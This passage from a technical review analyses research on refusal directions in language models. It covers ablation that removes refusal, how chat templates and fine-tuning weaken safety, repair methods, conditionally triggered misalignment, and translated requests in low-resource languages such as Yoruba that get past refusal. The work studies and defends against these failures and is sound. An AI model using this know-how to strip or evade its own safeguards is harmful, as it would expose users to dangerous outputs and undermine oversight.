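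Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) applied Arditi and colleagues' method to three masked diffusion language models in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They extracted refusal directions from template tokens on both sides of the request, then ablated them at all layers, token positions and steps. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The safety columns show how many replies Meta's Llama Guard 2 classified as safe.

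| Model and source of the direction | Refused | Classified as safe |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct, no ablation | 97% | 99% |
| Tokens before the request | 4% | 19% |
| Tokens after the request | 0% | 16% |
| LLaDA-1.5, no ablation | 98% | 100% |
| Tokens before the request | 6% | 20% |
| Tokens after the request | 7% | 19% |
| MMaDA-8B-MixCoT, no ablation | 26% | 50% |
| Tokens before the request | 12% | 25% |
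| Tokens after the request | 16% | 31% |

In all three models, the direction that performed best on the validation requests came from tokens after the request, but the table shows little difference between positions. A useful direction can come even from the header that introduces the user, provided its tokens can attend to the request. The success of post-instruction tokens in autoregressive models may therefore owe much to their position. Shnaidman and colleagues didn't extract directions from the request's own tokens, so their results can't show whether template tokens have an advantage over ordinary ones.

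In LLaDA-8B-Instruct, ablating the direction at the prompt's tokens accounted for most of the effect, and ablating it only at the reply's tokens was much weaker. Ablation had the most effect during the first few steps. The first reply tokens are similarly important in an autoregressive model, but an early step in a diffusion model can affect any part of the block of text the model is filling in.

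LLaDA's developers trained it mainly on English, Chinese and code, so Shnaidman and colleagues used machine-translated requests to test whether the direction transfers between English and Chinese. With the English direction ablated, the model refused 1 percent of the Chinese requests, and Llama Guard 2 classified 31 percent of the replies as safe. When they instead ablated a direction computed from Chinese requests, the model refused 3 percent of the English requests, and 9 percent of the replies were classified as safe. Without ablation, it refused 97 percent of the English requests and apparently 86 percent of the Chinese ones, though the published table doesn't make it entirely clear which language the second figure is for. For Chinese, the safety figures are more reliable than the refusal figures because the paper's list of refusal phrases is only in English.

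With the Chinese direction, 9 percent of replies to the English requests were safe, compared with 16 percent with the English direction, so changing the language did not weaken the intervention in that case. The template was the same in both languages, so these results don't show the effect of changing both together.

Finally, Shnaidman and colleagues ablated LLaDA's direction in the autoregressive Llama-3 8B and found no measurable change in refusal or safety. They conclude that the representation of refusal depends on the architecture. But there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same coordinates for the same concept, even if they have the same architecture. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two unrelated directions is typically about 1/64 in size. By the earlier formula for ablation with a mismatched direction, this would leave 99.98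 percent of Llama's refusal component in place, so one would expect the same lack of effect from any unrelated direction. Attributing the result to architecture would require evidence that directions do transfer between separately trained autoregressive models.

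## Training experiments that vary the template

Interventions on a finished chat model can show that its refusals depend on the template, but not how training produced that dependence. To study this, researchers train a chat model further under one template, then test it under the same template or a different one. If the training weakens refusal mainly under the training template, what the model learned is at least partly tied to that template.

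### Five templates for one mathematics dataset

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using five templates. GSM8K contains nothing harmful, so any loss of refusal is a side effect.

| Template | Text around the problem | Llama 2's instruction markers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" | no |
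| Plain Alpaca | a sentence about the task, with headings for the instruction and the response | no |
| Chat | the label "Question:" | yes |
| Chat Alpaca | the Alpaca sentence and headings | yes |
| Safety prompt | Meta's recommended safety instructions, then the label "Question:" | yes |

They trained a model with each template, repeated this with three random seeds, and tested every model under all five templates. To measure harm, they wrote DirectHarm4, a set of 400 plainly worded harmful requests of kinds that fine-tuned models often answer. GPT-4 judged which replies were harmful, using the same standard as Qi and colleagues. The table gives the results for the three test templates with instruction markers. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful replies, followed by the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

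| Training template | Tested with chat | Tested with chat Alpaca | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.8 / 20.3 | 4.8 / 20.6 | 0.0 / 6.5 |
| Plain | 7.8 / 31.9 | 9.4 / 27.0 | 0.4 / 23.8 |
| Plain Alpaca | 4.9 / 21.3 | 11.0 / 32.2 | 0.1 / 24.0 |
| Chat | 11.0 / 33.4 | 20.5 / 24.7 | 1.1 / 30.0 |
| Chat Alpaca | 8.1 / 15.6 | 46.4 / 33.1 | 1.0 / 21.8 |
| Safety prompt | 6.8 / 31.6 | 18.9 / 31.0 | 18.1 / 33.5 |

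After training with the chat template, the model solved 33.4 percent of the problems when tested with that template, up from 20.3 percent, but its rate of harmful replies rose from 2.8 to 11.0 percent. With the safety prompt at test time, it gave harmful replies to only 1.1 percent of requests and still solved 30.0 percent of the problems. Its rate of harmful replies rose even higher under the other three templates, to 20.5 percent with chat Alpaca and about 34 percent with each of the plain templates, where the original model's rates were 11.8 and 16.3 percent.

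So switching to a template that the model didn't train with is not safer in itself. The columns show the effect of matching templates, since each holds the test template fixed. In each column, the model trained with the test template gave the most harmful replies.

For models trained and tested with either the chat template or the safety prompt, the rates are 11.0 and 18.1 percent (average 14.5) when the training and test templates match, and 1.1 and 6.8 percent (average 4.0) when they differ. Each average includes each template once in training and once in testing, so one template being generally safer than the other can't explain the gap.

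### A safety prompt only at test time

Training with the safety prompt reduced safety more than training without it. When training and testing used the same template, harmful replies rose from 0 to 18.1 percent with the safety prompt, compared with 11.0 percent for the chat template. The model may have learned to ignore the safety instructions because they came before a question it had to answer in every training example. It was still noticeably less safe than before training when tested with a different safety prompt.

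Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is in use. This approach also worked with other safety prompts. One template reminds the model to be responsible before and after the request. When the reminder was present in both training and testing, 21.5 percent of replies were harmful, compared with 0.2 percent when it was present only in testing. Stopping training early gave a worse trade-off between mathematics and safety than this approach.

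Adding the safety prompt only after training also led to fewer harmful replies in two other models. Under the safety prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful replies 27.0 percent of the time if it had been trained with that prompt, and 4.5 percent if it had been trained with the chat template instead. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 48.0 and 19.0 percent, though the original model's rate was only 4.5 percent.

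The more general rule, that models are least safe when tested with the template they were trained with, is less reliable. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained and tested with the chat template, its rate of harmful replies fell slightly, from 27.3 percent before training to 22.8 percent. The model trained with the safety prompt had a higher rate under the chat template, 36.3 percent. Llama-2 models trained on OpenOrca, a broad collection of questions and reasoned answers, gave harmful replies to 43 to 46 percent of requests under chat Alpaca, whichever of the three chat-format templates they were trained with.

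Adding 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies to the mathematics data nearly eliminated harmful replies to similar requests. It helped less with requests that start like a mathematics problem and turn harmful at the end. The model trained and tested with the safety prompt still gave harmful replies to 12 percent of these requests, compared with 4 percent for the model given the prompt only in testing. Lyu and colleagues suggest that models can combine a skill learned under one template with safety instructions from another, but say they don't understand the mechanism.

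### Cues without safety instructions

A safety prompt tells the model how to behave, so some of its benefit may come from the model following instructions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, used a cue without instructions. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and 11 refusals, and put 150 random tokens before the system prompt in the refusal examples only. With the same tokens present at test time, the model failed to refuse 3.6 percent of harmful requests, about the same as the original model. After the same training without the random tokens, it failed to refuse 34.9 percent. Training can therefore tie refusal to arbitrary text. The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the rate fell from 60.0 to 14.9 percent.

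The cue can also be in the request. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions reworded to ask for a list or a poem. The attack success rate rose sharply when harmful requests asked for the same style. It made little difference whether the style came at the start or the end of the request. Mixing in instructions with no particular style reduced the effect.

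### Distillation with and without the chat template

In knowledge distillation, a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the next-token probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the template also matters in distillation. They trained three students on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 harmless instructions with human-written answers. Half of the training loss came from predicting the written answer and half from matching the teacher. They trained one version of each student with its own chat template and the other with a format like the plain Alpaca one. All tests in the table below used the chat template.

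| Student and teacher | Benchmark | Attack success before training | After plain-format training | After chat-format training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, from Llama-3.1 8B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, from Gemma 2 9B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, from Qwen2.5 7B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
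| | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Chat-format training reduced safety more than plain-format training in every row of the table. It also improved the students more at ordinary tasks, so the plain-format students may have stayed safer because less of what they learned carried over to the chat template. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because the plain-format Llama student was less safe on HarmBench than a more useful model from ordinary chat-format fine-tuning. But their argument relies on that student's HarmBench result of 29.8 percent, which looks like an outlier. Two other distillation losses gave about 12.5 percent with the same student and format, and nearly the same usefulness.

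Mixing the formats gives better evidence that usefulness and harm don't simply rise together. When half of Gemma's training examples used the chat template, its usefulness score was 29.6, close to the 30.2 from chat-format training alone, but its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was 38.9 percent instead of 51.4 percent.

Testing only with the chat template also understated the damage from plain-format training. On SORRY-Bench, plain-format training raised Gemma's attack success rate by 3.1 percentage points under the chat template but by 21.1 points under the plain format. For Llama, the increases were 0.6 and 15.5 points. Qwen's rate fell slightly under the chat template but rose by 12.7 points under the plain format. Chat-format training raised Gemma's rate by 51.6 points under the plain format, so its damage extended beyond the template used in training.

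The teacher and the student can also have different templates. Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was 16.9 percent when only the teacher used the chat template, 18.3 percent when only the student did, and 51.4 percent when both did. The first two figures are nearly the same, and almost all the damage required both, although Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template matters most. The low rate when only the student used the template is puzzling, because ordinary fine-tuning in the chat template, without a teacher, produced a rate of 53.2 percent. A teacher in a different format might limit what the student learns, but there are no usefulness scores for the mixed pairs that could confirm this.

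### Changes to the refusal direction

Budathoki and colleagues propose that repeated training on harmless conversations weakens learned associations between the template's role markers and refusal. They compared each student's refusal direction before and after distillation, measuring both with the chat template. The cosine similarity between the two directions was at least 0.97 in all three model families after plain-format training, but only 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama after chat-format training.

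This fits their proposal, but the harmless prompts used to compute the direction came from Dolly, which was also the training data. Chat-format training would change how a model represents Dolly instructions in the chat template, which would rotate the direction even if the representation of harmful requests stayed the same. Harmless prompts from another dataset would avoid this problem.

A small intervention on 40 harmful requests gives some causal evidence. Ablating the refusal direction in the chat-format students raised the attack success rate from 25 to 62.5 percent in Gemma and from 20 to 55 percent in Qwen, so the direction still supported some refusals in those models after distillation. In Llama the rate fell, but nine of the 40 replies became repetitive or off-topic. Adding the original direction to the plain-format students lowered the rate in all three families. Neither test shows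 that the rotation caused the loss of refusal. A more direct test would add the original direction to the chat-format students and check whether their lost refusals returned.

### Repairing refusal under one template

A developer may want to use one template to repair refusal that was damaged by training under another. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the case in which the developer doesn't know which template was used in the damaging training. They trained Llama-2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on a useful task mixed with 1,500 harmful examples, then repaired the models with either a minimal raw template or each model's native template. They also included a custom template that would be unknown to the person repairing the model.

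Their repair method starts from the damaged model and uses two fixed teachers. On harmful requests the student matches the original model's next-token probabilities, and on task examples it matches those of the damaged model, which has the useful skill. (On-policy distillation usually means that a student learns from text it has written itself, but the published algorithm has no step for this.)

The table shows results for Llama-2 with database queries as the task. The damage and the repair both used the native template, and the models were then tested on 700 new harmful requests under each template. Before repair, the damaged model's attack success rate was 62.1 percent.

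| Repair method | Raw template | Native template | Custom template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 18.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Two teachers | 19.7% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Correcting internal representations | 22.3% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Adding a safety vector to the weights | 24.1% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuning with extra weight on some tokens | 36.4% | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| Restoring some original weights | 42.3% | 30.9% | 2.3% |

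Guo and colleagues interpret the higher rates under the raw template as a sign that all these repairs depend on the prompt. But nearly all of the 19.7 percent rate for their own method was present before the damage. Neither the damage nor the repair used the custom template, and under that template the two-teacher method returned the model to its original rate.

Reversing the formats gives stronger evidence for template dependence. When the damage used the native template and the repair used the raw one, the attack success rate under the native template was still 35.6 percent after 1,500 repair examples and 26.0 percent after 6,500. Repair with the native template brought it to 2.4 percent. Guo and colleagues conclude that more data can't solve the problem, although the rate was still falling at the largest repair set they tried.

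Repair with the raw template can still restore refusal under the native template. When the damage had also used the raw template, the repair lowered the rate under the native template from 26.6 to 2.4 percent. In these experiments, repair worked best when it used the same template as the damage, and its benefits carried over to the other template.

In the first row of the table, the original Llama-2 answered harmfully about eleven times as often under the raw template as under the native one. This is hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation for the two-teacher method, which is that the original model's tendency to refuse is largely independent of the template. Because of this difference, a repair in the raw format copies a teacher that refuses less often. But that can't fully explain why the repair failed, because the same teacher in the same format succeeded when the damage was also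 in the raw template.

### Misalignment that returns with the training format

A model can also pass an ordinary evaluation because the prompts don't resemble the harmful part of its training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this in *Conditional misalignment* for a broader kind of misalignment than failure to refuse, which includes hostile or dangerous answers to everyday questions. They trained GPT-4o on different mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers were misaligned, even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code. But when a system prompt told the model to write its answer inside Python code, 22.3 percent of answers to the same questions were misaligned, even with only 20 percent insecure code in the training data.

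### Cause and internal mechanism

If two models differ only in their training template and are tested with the same template, any difference in their results comes from the training template or from chance. The GSM8K experiment with Llama-2 used three seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain its largest gaps. The OpenOrca results and the results with added safety examples come from single runs, so smaller differences there are weaker evidence of an effect.

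It is harder to tell which part of a template has the effect, because the chat and plain formats in the distillation experiments differ in their special tokens, wording, and how closely they resemble the model's earlier chat training. Removing particular markers at test time did not consistently account for the damage.

Training could also weaken refusal inside the model in several ways. It might damage the computation that produces a refusal signal at the template tokens. It might leave that signal intact but strengthen a competing tendency to answer in the training format. Or it might mainly change how replies begin, as in the fine-tuning experiments of Qi and colleagues.

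The third possibility could explain why chat-format training does more damage even if the template has no special role in safety. A chat model strongly tends to reply in a certain way in its own template, so training on human-written answers may require larger changes there than in a plain format. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that training on a model's own answers to Dolly and Alpaca questions led to much less harmful behaviour than training on human-written answers. Comparing the two kinds of answer under both templates would test this explanation.

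The mechanism may also differ between models. After chat-format distillation, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction fell by about half in Gemma, from 369 to 176. In Llama, it fell only from 20.4 to 18.5, even though the attack success rate on HarmBench more than tripled. The refusal signal may have weakened in Gemma, while in Llama it may have survived without controlling the reply. Copying each original model's activations at the template tokens into its fine-tuned version could test this. If that restored refusal in Gemma but not in Llama, fine-tuning probably damaged the computation up to those tokens in Gemma, and the way later computation uses the result in Llama.

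## English refusal directions tested in thirteen other languages

The training experiments changed the template but kept the requests in English. Wang and colleagues instead translated the requests into 13 languages, which in Llama 3 leaves the same five template tokens after each request. They found that the English refusal direction still controlled refusal in nearly all of these languages. The models also refused less often in most of them than in English, but their explanation for this difference is less well supported.

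### PolyRefuse

The PolyRefuse dataset starts from the English collections that Arditi and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate these into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. Every language has the same requests, so a difference in refusal between two languages must come from the language or the translation.

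The researchers checked the translations by translating the harmful test requests back into English and comparing them with the originals. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 100 is identical, Dutch scored 91.4, Thai 81.6 and Yoruba 72.4. This check can miss changes in how a request is phrased. In a published example, the English is an instruction to create a social media campaign, but the Korean version reads as a statement that somebody creates one. One example can't show how common this is, but a model may well treat a statement differently from an instruction.

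For each language, Wang and colleagues computed directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then used a further set of 32 to choose among them. The test set has 572 harmful requests. Before sampling, they removed harmful requests with a negative refusal score (a metric from Arditi and colleagues), so the model was more likely than not to start refusing the ones that remained.

Using only refused requests makes sense for finding a refusal direction, but it makes the examples less typical in languages where the model rarely refuses. Llama-3.1 8B refused only about 17 percent of the Yoruba test requests. At that rate, finding 128 refused requests would take about 750 candidates, and the resulting direction would be based on a small minority of harmful Yoruba requests.

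For Yoruba, the refusal openings in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 are Yoruba words for "I" or "me", but the opening in Llama-3.1 is "I", the same as for English. Llama's few refusals of Yoruba requests may therefore have been mostly in English.

### Refusal before any intervention

Wang and colleagues first measured the compliance rate of the unchanged models in each language. They translated replies into English where necessary and used a classifier, WildGuard, to identify refusals.

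| Language | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Yoruba requests got past all three models far more often than requests in the other languages, and Wang and colleagues class Yoruba as safety-misaligned. Rates for the other languages vary a good deal by model. Korean requests got past Llama-3.1 about 15 times as often as English ones, while Spanish, French and Italian requests got past it only slightly more often than English ones (2.3 to 2.6 percent).

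Wang and colleagues use the label "safety-aligned" loosely. They highlight rates above 10 percent, and Qwen2.5 exceeded that in ten of the 14 languages, including German, Chinese and Thai, which they later use as examples of safety-aligned languages.

### Ablating the English direction

They then extracted the refusal direction from English requests and ablated it while the models answered requests in the other languages. The models came in several sizes from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Compliance rose substantially in every model and every safety-aligned language, even in models that had refused well across languages, such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B.

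In Yoruba, Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57 percent of requests before ablation, so there were fewer refusals to remove. Ablation raised compliance to 87 percent, cutting refusals by about 70 percent.

In Llama-3.1, the ablation lowered the refusal rate on harmful English requests from 99 to 2 percent but barely changed the score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, which went from 68.5 to 68.0. Wang and colleagues also ablated two difference-in-means vectors that their selection procedure had not chosen. With one, the model still refused everything, and with the other it refused 55 percent. Both ablations lowered the MMLU score more than ablating the refusal direction did. So removing an arbitrary difference between harmful and harmless prompts isn't enough to eliminate refusal, at least in English. MMLU is also an English exam, so the ablation could have done more damage to the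 model's Thai or Korean without affecting that score.

A compliant reply can also be harmless. Wang and colleagues print Gemma's replies in several languages to a request for a demeaning social media campaign. In Korean, the model agreed to write the campaign after ablation but made it a positive one, and the Japanese reply was similar. Wang and colleagues say such replies are a fairly small fraction of the compliant ones, but the attack success rates would be somewhat lower than the compliance rates.

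### Directions from German, Chinese and Thai

Much of these models' training data is in English, so the English refusal direction might have worked in other languages because the models handle them partly through English. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish an English-centric hypothesis, that a direction from English transfers to other languages, from a stronger universal hypothesis, that directions from any language the model knows well are roughly interchangeable.

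They tested the stronger hypothesis by extracting directions from German, Chinese and Thai requests and ablating each in Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Refusal nearly disappeared in all the safety-aligned languages, and compliance was close to or above 90 percent whichever language the direction came from. In Yoruba, Gemma's compliance rose from about 58 percent to over 90 percent. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. Shnaidman and colleagues found that directions also transfer between English and Chinese in a diffusion model.

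Yoruba was the exception as a source language, because ablating its direction had little effect on most other languages. It worked better in Gemma, the model that refused most often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues conclude that a direction transfers only if the model is well aligned in the source language. The filter makes this result harder to interpret, since the Yoruba direction may also have come from a less representative set of requests.

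These results establish that the directions are interchangeable, but not that the mechanism is independent of English, since transfer from German to Thai would be expected either way. A model might convert German and Thai requests into a shared internal form that it learned mostly from English. A direction extracted from German would then be close to the English one, and so would work in Thai. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that language models use English as an intermediate step in some reasoning.

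All these tests also share the chat template, and the researchers extracted every direction at the post-instruction tokens. Subtracting the harmless average cancels whatever these tokens contribute equally to harmful and harmless prompts, so identical tokens don't automatically produce identical directions. But if models learn to summarise requests at these tokens in a form common to all languages, the directions might agree better there than at the end of the request or in a raw completion. The experiment supports transfer between languages within the chat template.

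### Adding a refusal direction

The reverse intervention worked less evenly. Wang and colleagues added refusal directions from English, German and Thai while the models processed harmful requests. This brought compliance close to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba, Gemma's compliance fell only from 58 to 28 percent.

The model still failed to refuse more than a quarter of the Yoruba requests after the researchers added the refusal direction. This may be partly because the intervention was too weak. Wang and colleagues scaled the vector by at most 1, and its full length is the average distance between harmless and harmful prompts in the source language. If harmful Yoruba requests start further from the point at which the model refuses, adding that vector won't be enough for all of them. A larger multiple might have worked, but it could also have made the replies incoherent.

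Adding the refusal direction doesn't repair refusal in a language, even where it makes the model refuse more harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the direction also makes a model refuse harmless requests, so a low compliance rate on harmful ones doesn't show that the model is better at telling the two apart.

### Parallel directions

Wang and colleagues argue that one language's refusal direction can replace another's because the directions are roughly parallel. They add that harmful requests trigger refusal less often outside English because these requests are less well separated from harmless ones.

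The evidence for the first part is cosine similarity. The researchers compared each language's refusal direction with the difference in means for every other language, at all post-instruction positions and layers. Similarity was high near the layer where they had extracted the direction, and peaked around layer 12 in Llama-3.1, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5 and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma 2.

Parallel refusal directions across languages would explain why ablation transfers so well. Ablating a direction that has cosine similarity $c$ with a language's own refusal direction leaves a fraction $1 - c^2$ of the refusal component, so a similarity of 0.9 leaves only 19 percent.

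The filter also limits this finding, because Wang and colleagues computed the directions from harmful requests that the model tended to refuse in each language. The high similarity shows that refused requests differ from harmless ones in much the same way in German and in Thai. Harmful requests that the model answers could differ from harmless ones along another direction, or hardly at all.

### Weaker separation outside English

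A model could have parallel refusal directions in two languages and still often fail to refuse in one of them. Suppose it refuses when the projection of a prompt's activation onto the refusal direction is above 5. Harmless prompts average 2 in every language, while harmful ones average 8 in English and 5.5 in Korean. The direction from harmless to harmful is the same in both languages, and ablating it would stop refusal in both. But many harmful Korean requests would fall below 5, so the model would answer them.

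Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reduced the activations to two dimensions and plotted them. Harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups in English, but the groups were closer together in other languages, especially for Llama-3.1. Harmful prompts that had bypassed refusal lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones.

They also tested this by intervention, using a "jailbreak vector", which is the average activation of harmful requests that bypassed refusal minus the average activation of those that were refused. Subtracting this vector from the activations of requests that had bypassed refusal made the models refuse most of them. In Llama-3.1, compliance fell from 100 percent to zero in German, Russian and Thai, and to 21.3 percent in Korean. Adding the vector to the activations of refused requests raised compliance from zero to between 20 and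 38 percent in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. In Llama-3.1, compliance rose to between 21 percent (Chinese) and 100 percent (Russian).

Some of these vectors may be averages of very few examples. Gemma complied with eight of the 572 German test requests (1.4 percent). The published results also leave out Yoruba, the language with by far the most failures.

A larger problem is that the vector probably contains the refusal signal itself, because its two groups differ in whether the model refused. Subtracting it should therefore restore refusal whatever had gone wrong earlier. The same problem affects the plots. Zhao and colleagues found that the last template token mainly represents refusal, while the end of the request represents harmfulness. Weak separation between harmful and harmless Korean requests at the template tokens could therefore mean either that the model fails to recognise the harm or that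 it recognises the harm but doesn't form a refusal. In the second case, the weak separation would describe the failure to refuse but not explain what caused it.

### The silhouette score

To put a number on the separation, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well data fall into groups. For each point $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other points in its own group and $b_i$ its average distance to the points in the other group. The point's score is

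$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i,\, b_i)}$$

and the silhouette score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, about 0 when they overlap, and negative when points tend to be nearer to the other group than to their own.

Suppose two harmful prompts lie at 6 and 8 on a line and two harmless ones at 1 and 3. The prompt at 6 is 2 away from the other harmful prompt and on average 4 away from the harmless ones, so its score is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. The prompt at 8 scores (6 − 2)/6, about 0.67. The harmless prompts have the same two scores by symmetry, so the average over all four prompts is about 0.58.

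English had the highest score in all three models, as the separation account predicts. The account explains the differences between the other languages much less well. The table lists the languages in order of their scores in Llama-3.1.

| Language | Llama-3.1 8B: silhouette score | Compliance | Gemma 2 9B: silhouette score | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4960 | 1.9% | 0.3063 | 0.4% |
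| Yoruba | 0.3165 | 82.9% | 0.2301 | 56.6% |
| Korean | 0.2531 | 29.2% | 0.2866 | 7.9% |
| Thai | 0.2406 | 10.0% | 0.2762 | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 0.2273 | 11.9% | 0.2831 | 3.1% |
| German | 0.2182 | 3.5% | 0.2878 | 1.4% |

In Llama-3.1, harmful and harmless requests are better separated in Yoruba than in German, yet the model complied with 82.9 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 percent in German. Among the five languages other than English, German is lowest on both separation and compliance, and Yoruba is highest on both. The order of the five is almost exactly the reverse of what the account predicts, which is that compliance falls as separation improves.

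Qwen2.5 has the same problem with Yoruba, which has a compliance rate of 74.0 percent even though its score of 0.2882 is second only to English. Gemma fits the account much better. For Gemma, Yoruba has the lowest score and the highest compliance rate, but Korean separates about as well as German and still fails more than five times as often.

Wang and colleagues limit their claim of universality to safety-aligned languages, attribute the poor transfer of the Yoruba direction to weak alignment in that language, and warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data. This is a reasonable limit on the claim about directions, but Yoruba still counts against the claim about separation, because that claim is meant to explain why some languages are poorly aligned. Korean, Thai and Chinese also count against it, since all three separate better than German in Llama-3.1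 but fail more often.

The Yoruba scores may not generalize to other models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports a score of 0.085 for Yoruba in Qwen2.5 14B, compared with 0.356 for English. In the same model, the refusal directions for Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik were not parallel to the English one.

### Why the score can miss a failure to refuse

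The silhouette score may be the wrong test of the account, because it uses distances in every dimension, while refusal seems to depend mostly on one. In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate is the amount along the refusal direction and the second reflects the topic. Two harmful prompts are at (5, 0) and (5, 12), and two harmless ones are at (0, 0) and (0, 12). Each point is 12 from the other member of its own group and on average 9 from the two points in the other group (5 and 13). Every point therefore scores (9 − 12)/12 = −0.25, which indicates bad clustering, even though the first coordinate separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. German requests in Llama-3.1 might be somewhat like this, with a wide spread of topics and a clear difference along the refusal direction.

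Harmful and harmless prompts can also be well separated while both groups are below the level at which the model refuses. If harmful Yoruba prompts averaged 3 along the refusal direction and harmless ones −3, the groups would be as far apart as if they averaged 8 and 2, but a model that refuses above 5 would answer nearly all of them. The score depends only on the distances between prompts, so it can't detect a shift that moves both groups equally.

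A more direct test would measure how far harmful requests lie along the refusal direction in each language, and how far along it the model starts to refuse. That threshold may differ between languages.

### Ablation and normal activity

The ablation results can't replace this measurement. They show that a model stops refusing when it loses a component of its activations, but not that the direction is normally active in that language, meaning that harmful requests raise the component well above its level for harmless ones.

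One reason is that ablation can only affect requests the model would otherwise refuse. For German in Llama-3.1, a compliance rate of 90 percent after ablation is a large change from the starting rate of 3.5 percent. In Yoruba, the model already complied with 82.9 percent of requests before ablation, and results on the remaining 17.1 percent cannot show whether the direction was active when it complied with the others.

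Ablation can also stop refusals that another signal triggered. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two components is above 5. In some language, the refusal direction contributes 3 for every prompt, and a different component contributes 4 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The totals are 7 and 3, so the model refuses only the harmful prompts. Ablating the refusal direction lowers the harmful total to 4 and stops refusal, even though that direction doesn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is less likely for German or Chinese, where the difference in means is roughly parallel to the English direction. It is harder to rule out for a language in which the researchers could only use requests that the model refused.

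Adding a direction has a similar limit. When adding an English refusal direction makes a model refuse in Yoruba, the result shows that the rest of the model can respond to that direction during a Yoruba conversation. It doesn't show that the model produces the direction on its own in Yoruba, because the experimenters supplied it.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, measured the activity more directly. They translated 385 harmful requests into 17 languages and paired each with a harmless version that differed only in the harmful phrase, so the two were similar in topic and style. They grouped the languages into four tiers by how much training data is available, and tested Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya-Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use.

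The gap between harmful and harmless requests along the main refusal direction was smaller outside English in every model.

| Model | Gap in English | Average gap in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Aya-Expanse 8B | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.8 | 0.75 |

For the languages with the least data, the gap was near zero in all three models. Ifebi and colleagues also looked for other refusal directions at right angles to the main one. These had gaps near or below zero outside English, so only the main direction carried over. This agrees with the high transfer that Wang and colleagues found, and it supports a version of their separation account in which separation along the refusal direction is what matters.

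The results also suggest that a model can recognise harm in a language and still not refuse. In the third tier, which includes Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, a linear probe trained on each language's own activations correctly picked out the harmful request from a random pair of one harmful and one harmless request at least 85 percent of the time. Yet Llama-3.1's average compliance rate on translated requests rose from about 8 percent in the first tier to over 70 percent in the third and fourth. Ifebi and colleagues describe the refusal mechanism in such cases as intact but untriggered.

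These measurements come from recorded activations, so they don't show that the smaller gap causes the failures. A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use. A causal test could take a harmful Turkish request that the model answers and raise its activations' component along the refusal direction to the level of the same request in English, leaving everything else unchanged. If the model then refused, but still answered harmless Turkish requests given the same increase, the small gap would be a much better explanation of why it had complied.

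## Refusal directions in low-resource languages

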